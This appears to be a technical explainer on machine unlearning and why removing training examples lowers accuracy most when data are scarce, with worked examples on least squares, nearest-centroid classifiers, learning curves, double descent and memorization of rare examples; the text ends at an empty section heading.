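# Unlearning and small training sets: why removing data can lower a model's accuracy when few examples remain

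## Deletion requests, retraining and the two kinds of data scarcity

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Removing examples can lower accuracy because a model that has learned from fewer examples usually makes more mistakes on new cases. A few deletions can have a large effect when only a few dozen examples remain, though they hardly matter when millions do. Accuracy can also fall because the procedure that edits the model has too little data to work from and damages what the model should have retained.

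Privacy law prompted much of the early work on unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and the California Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) adds that a participant may withdraw consent in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, or a model's owner may discover that some examples were outliers or contaminated. Sometimes the data should never have been included. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) mentions LAION-5B, a huge image collection that went offline for a time after child sexual abuse images were found in it.

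Deleting a stored record does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, in small steps that lower its error on the examples, and afterwards the model uses only those numbers. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) states that a trained model "implicitly stores information about its training data". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A network that trained on the photograph can reproduce the wrong label even after the file is deleted, while a network that never saw it would not.

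In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) split a deletion request into two steps, first erasing the record and then removing its effect on the model. They argue that the GDPR requires this order because it demands erasure "without undue delay". On their reading, the engineer who edits the model is no longer allowed to look at the examples it should forget, which would rule out most existing methods.

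### Retraining as the standard

Let $D$ be the full training set and $S$ the forget set, the examples to remove. Many papers call the remaining data, $D \setminus S$, the retain set. A training algorithm $A$ turns a dataset into a model, so the original model is $A(D)$. Retraining runs the same algorithm from scratch on the retain set to get $A(D \setminus S)$. This computation never uses the forget set, so the resulting model cannot contain any trace of it. Most researchers therefore judge other methods by how close they come to retraining, which Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) call the gold standard in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*.

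Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The standard for unlearning is therefore a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning is any procedure whose output has that same distribution. Retraining meets this definition automatically, and sharded training, which splits the data among several separate models, reduces the computation needed. Approximate unlearning instead edits the trained model to try to approximate $A(D \setminus S)$ with much less computation. The crudest such edit is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the error on the forget set.

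Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved limit on the mismatch. Let $U$ be the model that the unlearning procedure produces. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining lands in some set of models 20% of the time, the unlearning procedure may land there at most 22.1% of the time, plus $\delta$. With both numbers at zero the unlearning is exact. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes $e^{\varepsilon}$ as a bound on the probability of telling the two models apart, which is a useful intuition, though strictly the bound applies to the ratio between two probabilities.

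None of this guarantees an accurate model. If the retrained model is poor, a model certified to match it exactly will be poor too. Radić and colleagues also point out a loophole in some versions of the definition. Their version compares the unlearned model with what the procedure returns when given the retrained model and an empty deletion request. A procedure that ignored its inputs and always returned the same useless model would pass, so they also require that an empty request leave the model nearly unchanged. Work on deletion capacity, the number of examples a model can lose before its error passes a set limit, likewise treats accuracy as a separate requirement.

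Retraining is often too expensive, and sometimes the people who must carry out the deletion do not have the data. Xie and colleagues account for this by giving their unlearning procedure the trained model, the forget set and a random subsample of the remaining data, because the size of the full set or privacy rules may make the rest unavailable. This subsample, called the accessible sample, can range from a small fraction of the remaining data to all of it.

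An unlearning procedure with no access to the remaining data cannot always match retraining. Consider a simple learner that places its decision threshold at the smallest positive example. Suppose one training set has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce a threshold of 3. If the owner of the example at 3 asks for its deletion, retraining gives a threshold of 5 for the first set and 8 for the second. A procedure that receives only the trained model and the forget set has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot match retraining in both. Radić and colleagues use this observation to prove lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for several standard learners. For one of them, the hard-margin support vector machine (a linear classifier determined by a few boundary examples), they prove that no such procedure can offer a fixed finite $\varepsilon$ across all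 datasets and requests while staying useful. Giving the procedure some of the remaining data, or storing more information in the model during training, can avoid this problem.

### Three accuracies, read together

Researchers usually report accuracy on the forget set, the remaining data and a test set not used in training. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 approximate methods this way in *Deep Unlearn*. In one experiment, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet18, a common image-recognition network. They drew 4,250 training images at random as the forget set, which left 38,250, and averaged the results over ten starting points.

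| Model | Remaining data | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, untouched | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 98% | 55% | 54% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% |

Choosing an unlearning method requires looking at both test accuracy and forget-set accuracy. The original model, without any unlearning, ties for the best test accuracy in the table, while gradient ascent has the lowest forget-set accuracy but badly damages the model.

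The target accuracy on the forget set is 55%, the retrained model's score, rather than zero. The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten photographs, so it classifies them about as well as the test images. A score far above 55% suggests that the photographs still influence the model, as with the method that retrains only the last layers. A score far below 55% means the procedure has damaged the model's ability to classify those images more than deletion requires. The target depends on the forget set: if a request covers an entire class, a retrained classifier does not learn to predict that label, and its accuracy on the class is zero.

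Cadet and colleagues also combine the three accuracies into one score. They divide each accuracy by the retrained model's, take the distance from 1, and add the three distances, so a lower score means a closer match to the retrained model. Further training on the remaining data scores 0.05, the original model 0.85 and gradient ascent 1.61. Gradient ascent deserves its poor score, but because the measure ranks doing nothing above it, the three accuracies should also be read separately. Matching accuracies don't prove that the deleted data's influence is gone, so researchers also use membership inference attacks, which try to guess from a model's errors whether an example was in its training set. Here the attack was right 73% of the time against the original model and 49% against the retrained one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

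### Too little data left, or too little within reach

The retrained model makes it possible to split a fall in test accuracy, $a$, into two parts:

$$a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{retrained}}) + (a_{\text{retrained}} - a_{\text{unlearned}})$$

The difference in accuracy between the original model and the retrained one is due to losing the data, while the difference between the retrained model and the unlearned one is due to the unlearning method. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 32 points, of which 1 came from the deletion and 31 from the method. Xie and colleagues make a similar split in their theory, dividing the unlearned model's error into an "oracle term" and an "unlearning cost".

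Suppose a clinic has trained a classifier on 60 scans, one per patient, and 15 patients withdraw their consent. The clinic can quickly retrain on the other 45 scans, so the unlearning method need not add any error. But the new model has learned from three quarters as many scans, and any accuracy it loses is due to the missing data. A better unlearning method cannot recover that accuracy if it aims to match retraining. If a model that was edited instead of retrained does clearly better than the retrained one, without outside data or a better training recipe, the most likely explanation is that it still retains information from the 15 deleted scans.

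A large speech recogniser is in the opposite position. OpenAI trained Whisper large-V3 on more than 5 million hours of labelled audio, which it has not released. Removing one speaker's recordings would leave almost all of that audio, so a retrained model would presumably transcribe as well as before. An outside team cannot retrain the model, however, and may have only a few hours of public audio to guide its edits. That audio substitutes for the remaining training data but is not a sample of it. Any serious loss of accuracy here comes from the unlearning method rather than from having too little training data left.

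Shamsian and colleagues tested a small version of this problem on Whisper-Tiny, using LibriSpeech, a public collection of about 1,000 hours of English speech. They tried to make the model forget one speaker, with access to a tenth of the other training recordings. Before unlearning, the model got 11% of the words in the test set wrong. Four methods made it fail on that speaker, but they also raised its test error to between 14% and 100%. All four used the same recordings, so the differences came from the methods.

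The word "retrain" can hide the difference between these two situations. In an experiment with ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Shamsian and colleagues report a test accuracy of 5.7% for a "Retrain" model, against 69.8% for the original. They trained the "Retrain" model from scratch on only the accessible sample of 10,000 images, roughly ten per class, rather than on all the remaining data, and they call the comparison inappropriate when data are scarce. It would be a serious mistake to read the 5.7% as the accuracy that remains after deleting 5,000 images from ImageNet.

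### What "few-shot" refers to

Papers use "few-shot" to refer to different kinds of scarcity. In ordinary machine learning it means adapting a model to a task with a handful of training examples, and *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses it in that sense when it introduces the learning techniques it borrows. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) applies it to examples in a language model's prompt. In *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022), Yoon, Nam and colleagues use it to mean that the person who requests the removal can supply only a few examples from the forget set, the data that should be removed. Song and colleagues mean that few of the remaining examples are accessible, and they test their method with 5% of the original data.

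"Zero-shot" is also used inconsistently. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) applies the term to a method that uses the forget set but none of the remaining data. Song and colleagues reserve it for methods that use no original data, and call a method "zero-glance" if it never uses the forget set.

### Unlearning and "untraining"

A shortage of forget examples causes a different problem, which Yoon and colleagues illustrate with handwritten digits. Suppose that hundreds of sevens with a bar through the stem are labelled 2 in the training set, and that someone notices only a few and asks for their removal. Retraining without those few still uses hundreds of mislabelled sevens. The new model may well still read a seven with a bar as a 2, in which case the requester has gained nothing even though the procedure met the retraining standard exactly.

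Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field uses "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to remove the influence of the particular examples in the forget set $S$, and its target is $A(D \setminus S)$. They would keep "unlearning" for the second, which is to remove a whole behaviour or concept when the forget set contains only some instances of it. Its target is $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every training example of the behaviour. The two targets are the same when the forget set contains all of those examples. Privacy requests call for untraining, which is also what the standard $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition describes, while removing dangerous knowledge from a model is unlearning. Most papers, including most of those on accuracy after deletion, use "unlearning" for both.

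The choice of target affects how much a method appears to reduce accuracy. In the Whisper experiment, the researchers ran each method until the model got at least 75% of the words in the speaker's training recordings wrong. A model that had never heard that speaker would probably transcribe them about as well as any other stranger, with an error near 11%. The researchers therefore went further than either target requires, which may have caused some of the collateral damage.

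Triantafillou and colleagues use two quantities to work out how untraining should change a model's predictions. An example's self-influence is how much training on it raises the chance of a correct answer on that same example, and its cross-influence is the same effect on a different example. If both are low, removing the example changes nothing. If only self-influence is high, the model starts to fail only on the deleted example. If both are high, the model gets worse on other examples too. Their illustration is a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles because many other circles remain in the training set, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. In a training set of 45 scans, many more of the examples are likely to have few similar ones, as the star does.

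## What perfect retraining loses when a small dataset shrinks

The clinic that retrains on 45 scans instead of 60 meets the retraining standard exactly, but its new model will probably be worse. How much worse depends on how fast the model's error was still falling as the last scans were added. A learning curve shows this by plotting error on new cases against the number of training examples. Retraining after random deletions moves the model back along that curve.

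### Why the curve is steepest when data are few

One training set may be luckier than another, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average over training sets of a given size. Write $T_n$ for a random training set of $n$ examples and $R$ for a model's expected error on new data. The curve is

$$\bar R_n = \mathbb{E}\,[R(A(T_n))]$$

and deleting $k$ random examples costs $\bar R_{n-k} - \bar R_n$ on average. Real requests are not always random. Deletions that fall mostly on one class, or that someone chooses to do the most harm, can cost much more.

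Many measured curves roughly follow a power law,

$$\bar R_n \approx C n^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the error that no amount of data removes, $C$ sets the size of the removable part and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks. For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, $\alpha$ is typically 1/2 or 1, according to Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*. Large neural networks tend to improve more slowly, and *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) puts their $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2. The support for power laws in deep learning is mostly empirical. It goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which charted learning curves across a broad range of applications.

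The slope of this curve is $-\alpha C n^{-\alpha-1}$, so deleting an example raises the error more when $n$ is smaller. With $C = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, going from 1,000 examples to 990 raises the error by 0.00016, while going from 40 to 30 raises it by 0.024, about 150 times as much. This is partly because ten examples are a larger share of 40 than of 1,000. But deleting the same share also raises the error more in a small dataset. Losing a quarter of the examples multiplies the removable error by about 1.15 at any size, and a small dataset has more removable error to begin with.

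The power law does not hold for very small datasets. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* describes a region where a model has so little data that it can do no better than guess from the overall frequency of the answers. Deleting examples there barely lowers accuracy because the model has hardly any to lose. Real learning curves therefore tend to be steepest just above this region. Viering and Loog also conclude that no single formula fits all learners, so the power law is a rough guide, and for some learners error even rises as data are added.

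### Least squares with 20 parameters

For one common method, mathematicians know the curve exactly. Suppose that a quantity is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus random noise of variance 1, and that the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Least squares estimates the weights by minimising the squared error on the training examples. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, $\beta$ the true weights and $\eta$ the noise. The estimate $\hat\beta$ misses the truth by

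$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \eta$$

With these inputs, the excess risk (the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) is the squared length of that miss. Averaging over the noise gives the sum of the $p$ diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and each entry averages $1/(n-p-1)$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}] = \frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

whenever $n$ is at least $p + 2$. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this result to Breiman and Freedman and extend it to cases with fewer examples than parameters.

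Let $p = 20$. Deleting 10 of 1,000 examples raises the excess risk from 0.0204 to 0.0206, while deleting 10 of 40 raises it from 1.05 to 2.22. The second increase is about 5,500 times as large as the first, even though the retraining is perfect in both cases. Deleting 250 of the 1,000, the same share as 10 of 40, would raise the risk only to 0.027.

The denominator explains why removing data hurts accuracy so much when the dataset is small. Fitting 20 weights uses up about 20 examples, and only the surplus, $n-p-1$, averages out the noise. The surplus is 19 with 40 examples and 9 with 30, so losing a quarter of the data removes more than half of it.

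Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that no method using only the remaining examples beats least squares in the worst case over all possible true weights. He also shows that a different input distribution would hardly help, since the worst-case risk is always at least $p/(n-p+1)$, or 1.82 with 30 examples. These results concern the worst case, so someone with good reason to think the true weights are small can still do better by shrinking the estimates towards zero.

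The same arithmetic applies to the deleted example itself. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, derive an identity for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With no penalty it reduces to

$$r_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{r_{\text{original}}}{1-h}$$

where $r$ is the model's error on the deleted example and $h$, the example's leverage, measures how strongly that example pulls the fit towards itself. Leverage averages $p/n$. With 1,000 examples that is 0.02, and retraining without a typical example raises the error on it by about 2%. With 40 examples it is 0.5, and the error doubles.

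### Five examples per class

An equally simple case in classification is the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closest average. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) uses a version of this rule in which a neural network first converts each example into a vector. If that network never trained on the example to be forgotten, exact unlearning only requires subtracting the example's vector from the class total and dividing by the number of examples left.

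If a class has $m$ examples with average $c$, deleting the example $x$ shifts the average by

$$c_{\text{new}} - c = \frac{c-x}{m-1}$$

Deleting one of five examples moves their average directly away from the deleted example by a quarter of the distance between the two. With 500 examples, the average moves by 1/499 of that distance.

Suppose each example is a single score, class A has scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and class B has an average of 10. The average for A is 4, so the boundary, halfway between the two averages, is at 7. Deleting the 6 lowers A's average to 3.5 and the boundary to 6.75. The classifier now puts a new member of class A with a score of 6.9 in class B, although it would have classified it correctly before the deletion. If A had 500 examples with the same average, deleting a 6 would move the boundary by only 0.002.

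On average, deleting an example makes the estimate of the class's true centre worse, though a particular deletion can improve it, for example when the deleted point was an outlier. If the examples scatter around the true centre with total variance $v$, the average of $m$ examples has an expected squared error of $v/m$. Going from five examples to four raises this error by 25%, while going from 500 to 499 raises it by 0.2%.

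A retrained model's error on a deleted record depends largely on whether a similar example remains, as with the circles and the star in the previous section. Polat and colleagues call the expected value of this error the deletion floor. They measured it on synthetic datasets made of 90 families of similar records and 160 isolated ones, over 300 trials per setting. When the deleted record was the only member of its family, the median floor was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test error. With one relative left in the training set, it was 0.041 times that error, about eight times lower, and with 15 relatives it was 0.020 times. The first relative accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The effect depends on the model fitting that relative well and on similar records having similar answers, which the synthetic data ensured.

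### What pretraining changes

Few people now train a neural network from scratch on 45 scans. Most start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from a large dataset, and adjust it to the small one. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate from the small dataset. In the least-squares example, suppose that pretraining has condensed the 20 inputs into 5 combinations that capture the whole relationship. Deleting 10 of 40 examples then raises the excess risk by 0.06, from 0.147 to 0.208, instead of by 1.17.

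If the five combinations miss part of the relationship, the missing part counts as additional noise in Belkin and colleagues' formula and raises the risk at every dataset size. The calculation also assumes that the deleted examples were not in the pretraining data. If they were, adjusting the model again on the remaining examples would not remove their influence.

Measured curves partly match this picture. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) trained models to detect structural heart problems from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using progressively smaller samples of one dataset, and fitted the power law above to the results. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. By their fits, cutting the training set from 500 examples to 250 lowers the AUROC of the model ECGFounder by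 0.034 if it is trained from scratch and by 0.018 if it is pretrained. The same cut lowers the AUROC of another model, ECG-CPC, by 0.019 from scratch and by 0.018 with pretraining. Pretraining made ECG-CPC more accurate at both sizes but hardly changed how much accuracy it lost.

A model's accuracy at a given training set size is therefore separate from how much accuracy it loses when data is deleted. Pretraining reduces that loss only if its advantage over training from scratch is larger after the deletion than before. This seems to be the case in medical image segmentation, where *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that the advantage was greatest with the smallest training sets, averaging 3 points of Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) with only ten cases.

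*When Does Small Data Work?* (2026) compared two methods of classifying crowd density: TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tabular data, and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees from scratch. TabPFN-3's advantage was almost constant as the dataset shrank. With 256 labelled examples, it scored 0.665 and boosting scored 0.637. With 16, they scored 0.588 and 0.556. Both lost about 0.08, mostly between 64 examples and 16, as the shape of the curve would suggest.

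Recordings of brain activity show the opposite pattern. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with identical architectures trained from scratch and found that pretraining helped more as labelled data increased. When data is deleted, a pretrained model would therefore lose more performance than the same architecture trained from scratch, even if it still performed better. One possible reason is that a pretrained model needs a certain amount of labelled data before it can adapt its general features to the task.

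### A measured curve: one person's email

In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) measured how a fine-tuned model's accuracy changes with the number of training examples, down to very small datasets. The task was to sort one person's email by type. He fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, by training small sets of additional weights attached to their layers. For comparison, he trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on counts of words and character sequences. He registered his hypotheses before the fine-tuning runs and tested every model on the same 135 emails. The table gives the percentage of emails each model sorted correctly, averaged over two runs except where there was no training.

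| Training labels | 0.8B model | 4B model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 53.3 | – |
| 50 | 49.3 | – | 68.1 |
| 100 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| 200 | 70.4 | – | 74.1 |
| 300 | 77.8 | – | 73.3 |
| 400 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 75.2 |
| 587 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 73.3 |

Each smaller set was a subset of the larger ones, so reading the table upwards is much like deleting emails and retraining. The 0.8B model's accuracy falls by less than one point when 400 labels are cut to 300, and by 18 points when 100 are cut to 50. Accuracy appears to rise by 4 points when 587 labels are cut to 400, but that is a difference of about six test emails. The 95% interval around one of these accuracies is about 15 points wide, so the gain may well be noise. The 18-point drop is much harder to attribute to noise, although it comes from one inbox.

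With 50 labels, the fine-tuned model did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, and worse than always guessing the most common type, which would have scored 58.5%. The logistic regression, which had no pretraining, lost only 2 points between 100 labels and 50. Pretraining therefore doesn't always flatten the curve. Lucca held back a tenth of each training set to decide when to stop, so fine-tuning had to set additional weights throughout the network using about 45 emails. The number of quantities the small dataset must determine seems to matter more than whether the model is pretrained.

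When a dataset shrinks, the owner of a model can switch to an algorithm that copes better with the new size. Al-Masud and colleagues found that, among pretrained ECG models, ECG-JEPA did best with fewer than about 1,000 training examples and ECG-CPC did best with more. Even with the same algorithm, settings chosen for the full dataset may no longer suit the remaining data. Viering and Loog warn that the best settings can depend strongly on the training set size $n$, and recommend tuning them again at each size. Some of the lost accuracy in a retraining experiment with fixed settings may therefore be avoidable.

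### When fewer examples give a better model

Removing data sometimes lowers the error. One cause is double descent, in which error falls as data are added, rises to a peak and then falls again. The least-squares example shows how it happens. With fewer examples than parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one whose weights have the smallest squared length. Belkin and colleagues give its exact risk. With noise of variance 1 and true weights of squared length 1, the excess risk is

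$$\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

when $n$ is at most $p-2$. The first term is the part of the true weights that so few examples cannot reveal, and the second is the noise that the model has fitted.

The table again uses $p = 20$. Its last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty and uses a standard approximation for large $p$, in which the excess risk $r$ solves $pr^2 + nr - p = 0$.

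| Examples | Least squares or minimum-norm fit | Ridge, best penalty (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.55 |
| 19 to 21 | infinite | about 0.6 |
| 15 | 4.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.78 |

Deleting 20 of 30 examples lowers the risk from 2.22 to 1.61. The risk peaks in between because, with about as many examples as parameters, only one set of weights fits the data exactly. Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that those weights must become very large to reproduce the noise in every example. The noise averages out when there are many more examples than parameters, and when there are many fewer, the model has enough freedom to fit the data with small weights.

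A deletion helps in this way only if it crosses the peak or starts just below it. Deleting 5 of the 30 examples would instead more than double the risk. Even when deletion improves the model, the result may not be worth using. Here a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1, lower than any unpenalised fit in the table. With less noise, the improvement can be worthwhile. Nakkiran's main example has 1,000 parameters and noise of variance 0.01. His approximate formula gives an excess risk of about 1.00 with 990 examples and 0.19 with 900, so deleting a random 9% of the data would remove most of the error.

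A well-chosen penalty removes the peak, a result Belkin and colleagues attribute to Hastie and co-workers. The ridge column shows this, since every deletion now raises the risk. Going from 40 examples to 30 raises it by 0.09 with the penalty, instead of 1.17 without it. This doesn't contradict Mourtada's theorem, because choosing the penalty uses knowledge of how large the true weights are. In practice one would estimate the best penalty from the data and do somewhat worse. The number of parameters does not always predict where a peak will occur. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes cases where the peak occurs at dataset sizes well above that number.

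Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured learning curves for about two dozen standard algorithms on 72 real datasets. In 11.1% of the curves, the error rose significantly at some point as data were added. They found a double-descent peak in 4.4%, which is within the test's worst-case false-alarm rate of 5%. However, the peaks were concentrated in methods closely related to least squares. For one of these, linear discriminant analysis, the peak came where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of input features, as theory predicts. Decision trees almost never showed anomalies. The study used default settings throughout, so tuning might remove some of the anomalies.

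Deleting bad examples is a more familiar way to improve a model, but in a small dataset they have to be quite bad. In the earlier case of least squares with 20 parameters, the excess risk is proportional to the average noise variance across the examples. If 10 of 1,000 examples have noisier labels than the rest, deleting them lowers the risk once their noise variance is about twice that of the others. If the dataset has only 40 examples, the noise variance of those ten has to be more than five times as large, because losing ten examples raises the risk so much by itself. This assumes that the errors are random. Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction do more harm, so removing them helps sooner.

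Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) mislabelled some photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Retraining without those photographs recovered most of the lost accuracy. They then replaced 60% of the training photographs with randomly labelled pictures of other things. The model trained on everything scored 95.11%, and retraining without the foreign pictures lowered this to 90.98%. They argue that the foreign pictures did not contradict the correct labels and still helped the network learn general visual features, while removing them left it with only 20,000 images. Oddly, the contaminated model had exactly the same accuracy when only 30% of the photographs were foreign, even though it then had 15,000 more genuine ones to learn from, so the size of the drop should be treated with some caution.

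Removing mislabelled examples also works less well if many of them go unnoticed, as with the barred sevens in the previous section. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods for correcting corrupted training data degrade rapidly once the forget set contains less than 80% of the corrupted examples.

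## When deletions fall on rare classes and groups

A dataset can be large overall and still contain only a few dozen examples of one class. The learning curves in the previous section treat all training examples the same, but accuracy on a class depends mostly on how many of its own examples remain. If only 40 of 10,000 scans show a particular disease, the dataset is small for learning to recognize that disease.

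Suppose that 20 patients withdraw their consent and all of them have the disease. Overall accuracy is an average over the classes,

$$a = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is that class's share of the test cases. Let the model classify 95% of the other scans correctly. Let its error on the disease be 30% with 40 examples, and inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Halving the examples then raises that error to 42%, so accuracy on the disease falls from 70% to 58%. Overall accuracy only falls from 94.90% to 94.85%, which is five more mistakes in 10,000 scans.

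The model becomes less accurate on the class because it has fewer examples of what the disease looks like and because it learns that the disease is rarer. A classifier that outputs probabilities takes into account both the evidence in a scan and how common each class was in training, and halving a class's share halves its odds. A scan that had a 60% probability of showing the disease (odds of 3 to 2) drops to 43% (3 to 4), and the classifier now labels it healthy. Showing the model the other 20 scans twice as often would correct the odds but not replace the missing information.

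Tests with random deletions rarely reveal this problem. Twenty scans drawn at random from the 10,000 would include none of the 40 about 92% of the time. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers often test on uniformly random deletions, while real requests depend on people's wishes, circumstances and social circles. For example, the members of an authors' guild might vote to withdraw all their novels together. In their image experiments, deletions chosen by Shapley value (an example's average contribution to accuracy across possible training sets) clearly did more damage than random ones. The simulated requesters were trying to do harm, so this result shows what can happen in a bad case rather than predicting the effect of real requests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations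 in Large Language Model Unlearning*, raise a similar objection to privacy tests that delete random data.

### Rare examples and the long tail

Examples can also be rare within a common class. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species taken from different angles. Many subpopulations are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. In Feldman's model, a learner often cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has trained on a member.

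A single example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, where $n$ is the size of the training set, then memorizing the example's label will help with new cases. If the example is a freak that will hardly ever recur, memorizing it gains almost nothing. Since the learner cannot tell these apart, it has to memorize both to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman measures the memorization of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

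$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{-i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h$ is a model trained on all the data and $h_{-i}$ is one trained without example $i$. This is the example's self-influence, as defined earlier, and it is also the accuracy that exact unlearning takes away on the deleted example itself.

Feldman calculates the effect on error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. When an example is the only one from its subpopulation, failing to fit it adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples. About 17% of the examples are of this kind, so a learner that fits them badly loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. His theorem concerns learners that do not memorize, but deletion has much the same effect, because a retrained model cannot memorize an example it never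 saw. Deleting one such example from 50,000 adds about one mistake per 100,000 new cases. In a dataset of 50, however, a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$ makes up 2% of new cases.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 networks on random subsets containing 70% of the images, then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorized images included outliers and mislabelled images as well as useful rare cases.

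Their more direct evidence comes from 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, that each depended strongly on exactly one training image. Training on that image raised the model's estimated chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points, and in most cases the two pictures looked alike. Deleting the training image would therefore make the model noticeably worse on a similar picture it had never seen.

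Later experiments showed a similar effect in networks that learn visual features from unlabelled images. In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), removing the most memorized images from the pretraining data hurt later classification and depth estimation more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

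Other results are less favourable. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports that removing the ImageNet examples with the lowest self-influence hurt accuracy more than removing the same share with the highest. That study approximated self-influence mathematically instead of comparing retrained networks, and many of its high-scoring images looked ambiguous or mislabelled, so the two studies may have removed rather different images. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2025) that memorization can also do harm, since a network generalizes especially badly when it relies on a misleading pattern that fits most of the data and memorizes the exceptions.

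*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training examples. This measure did not correlate with Feldman's scores, which the paper takes as evidence that less memorization is not directly linked to better generalization. Feldman's score is still the relevant one for deletion because it is defined by what happens when an example is missing. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether the theory's idealized settings carry over to typical datasets. There is stronger evidence that some predictions depend on a single training example than that memorization is generally necessary.

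### Requests concentrated in one group

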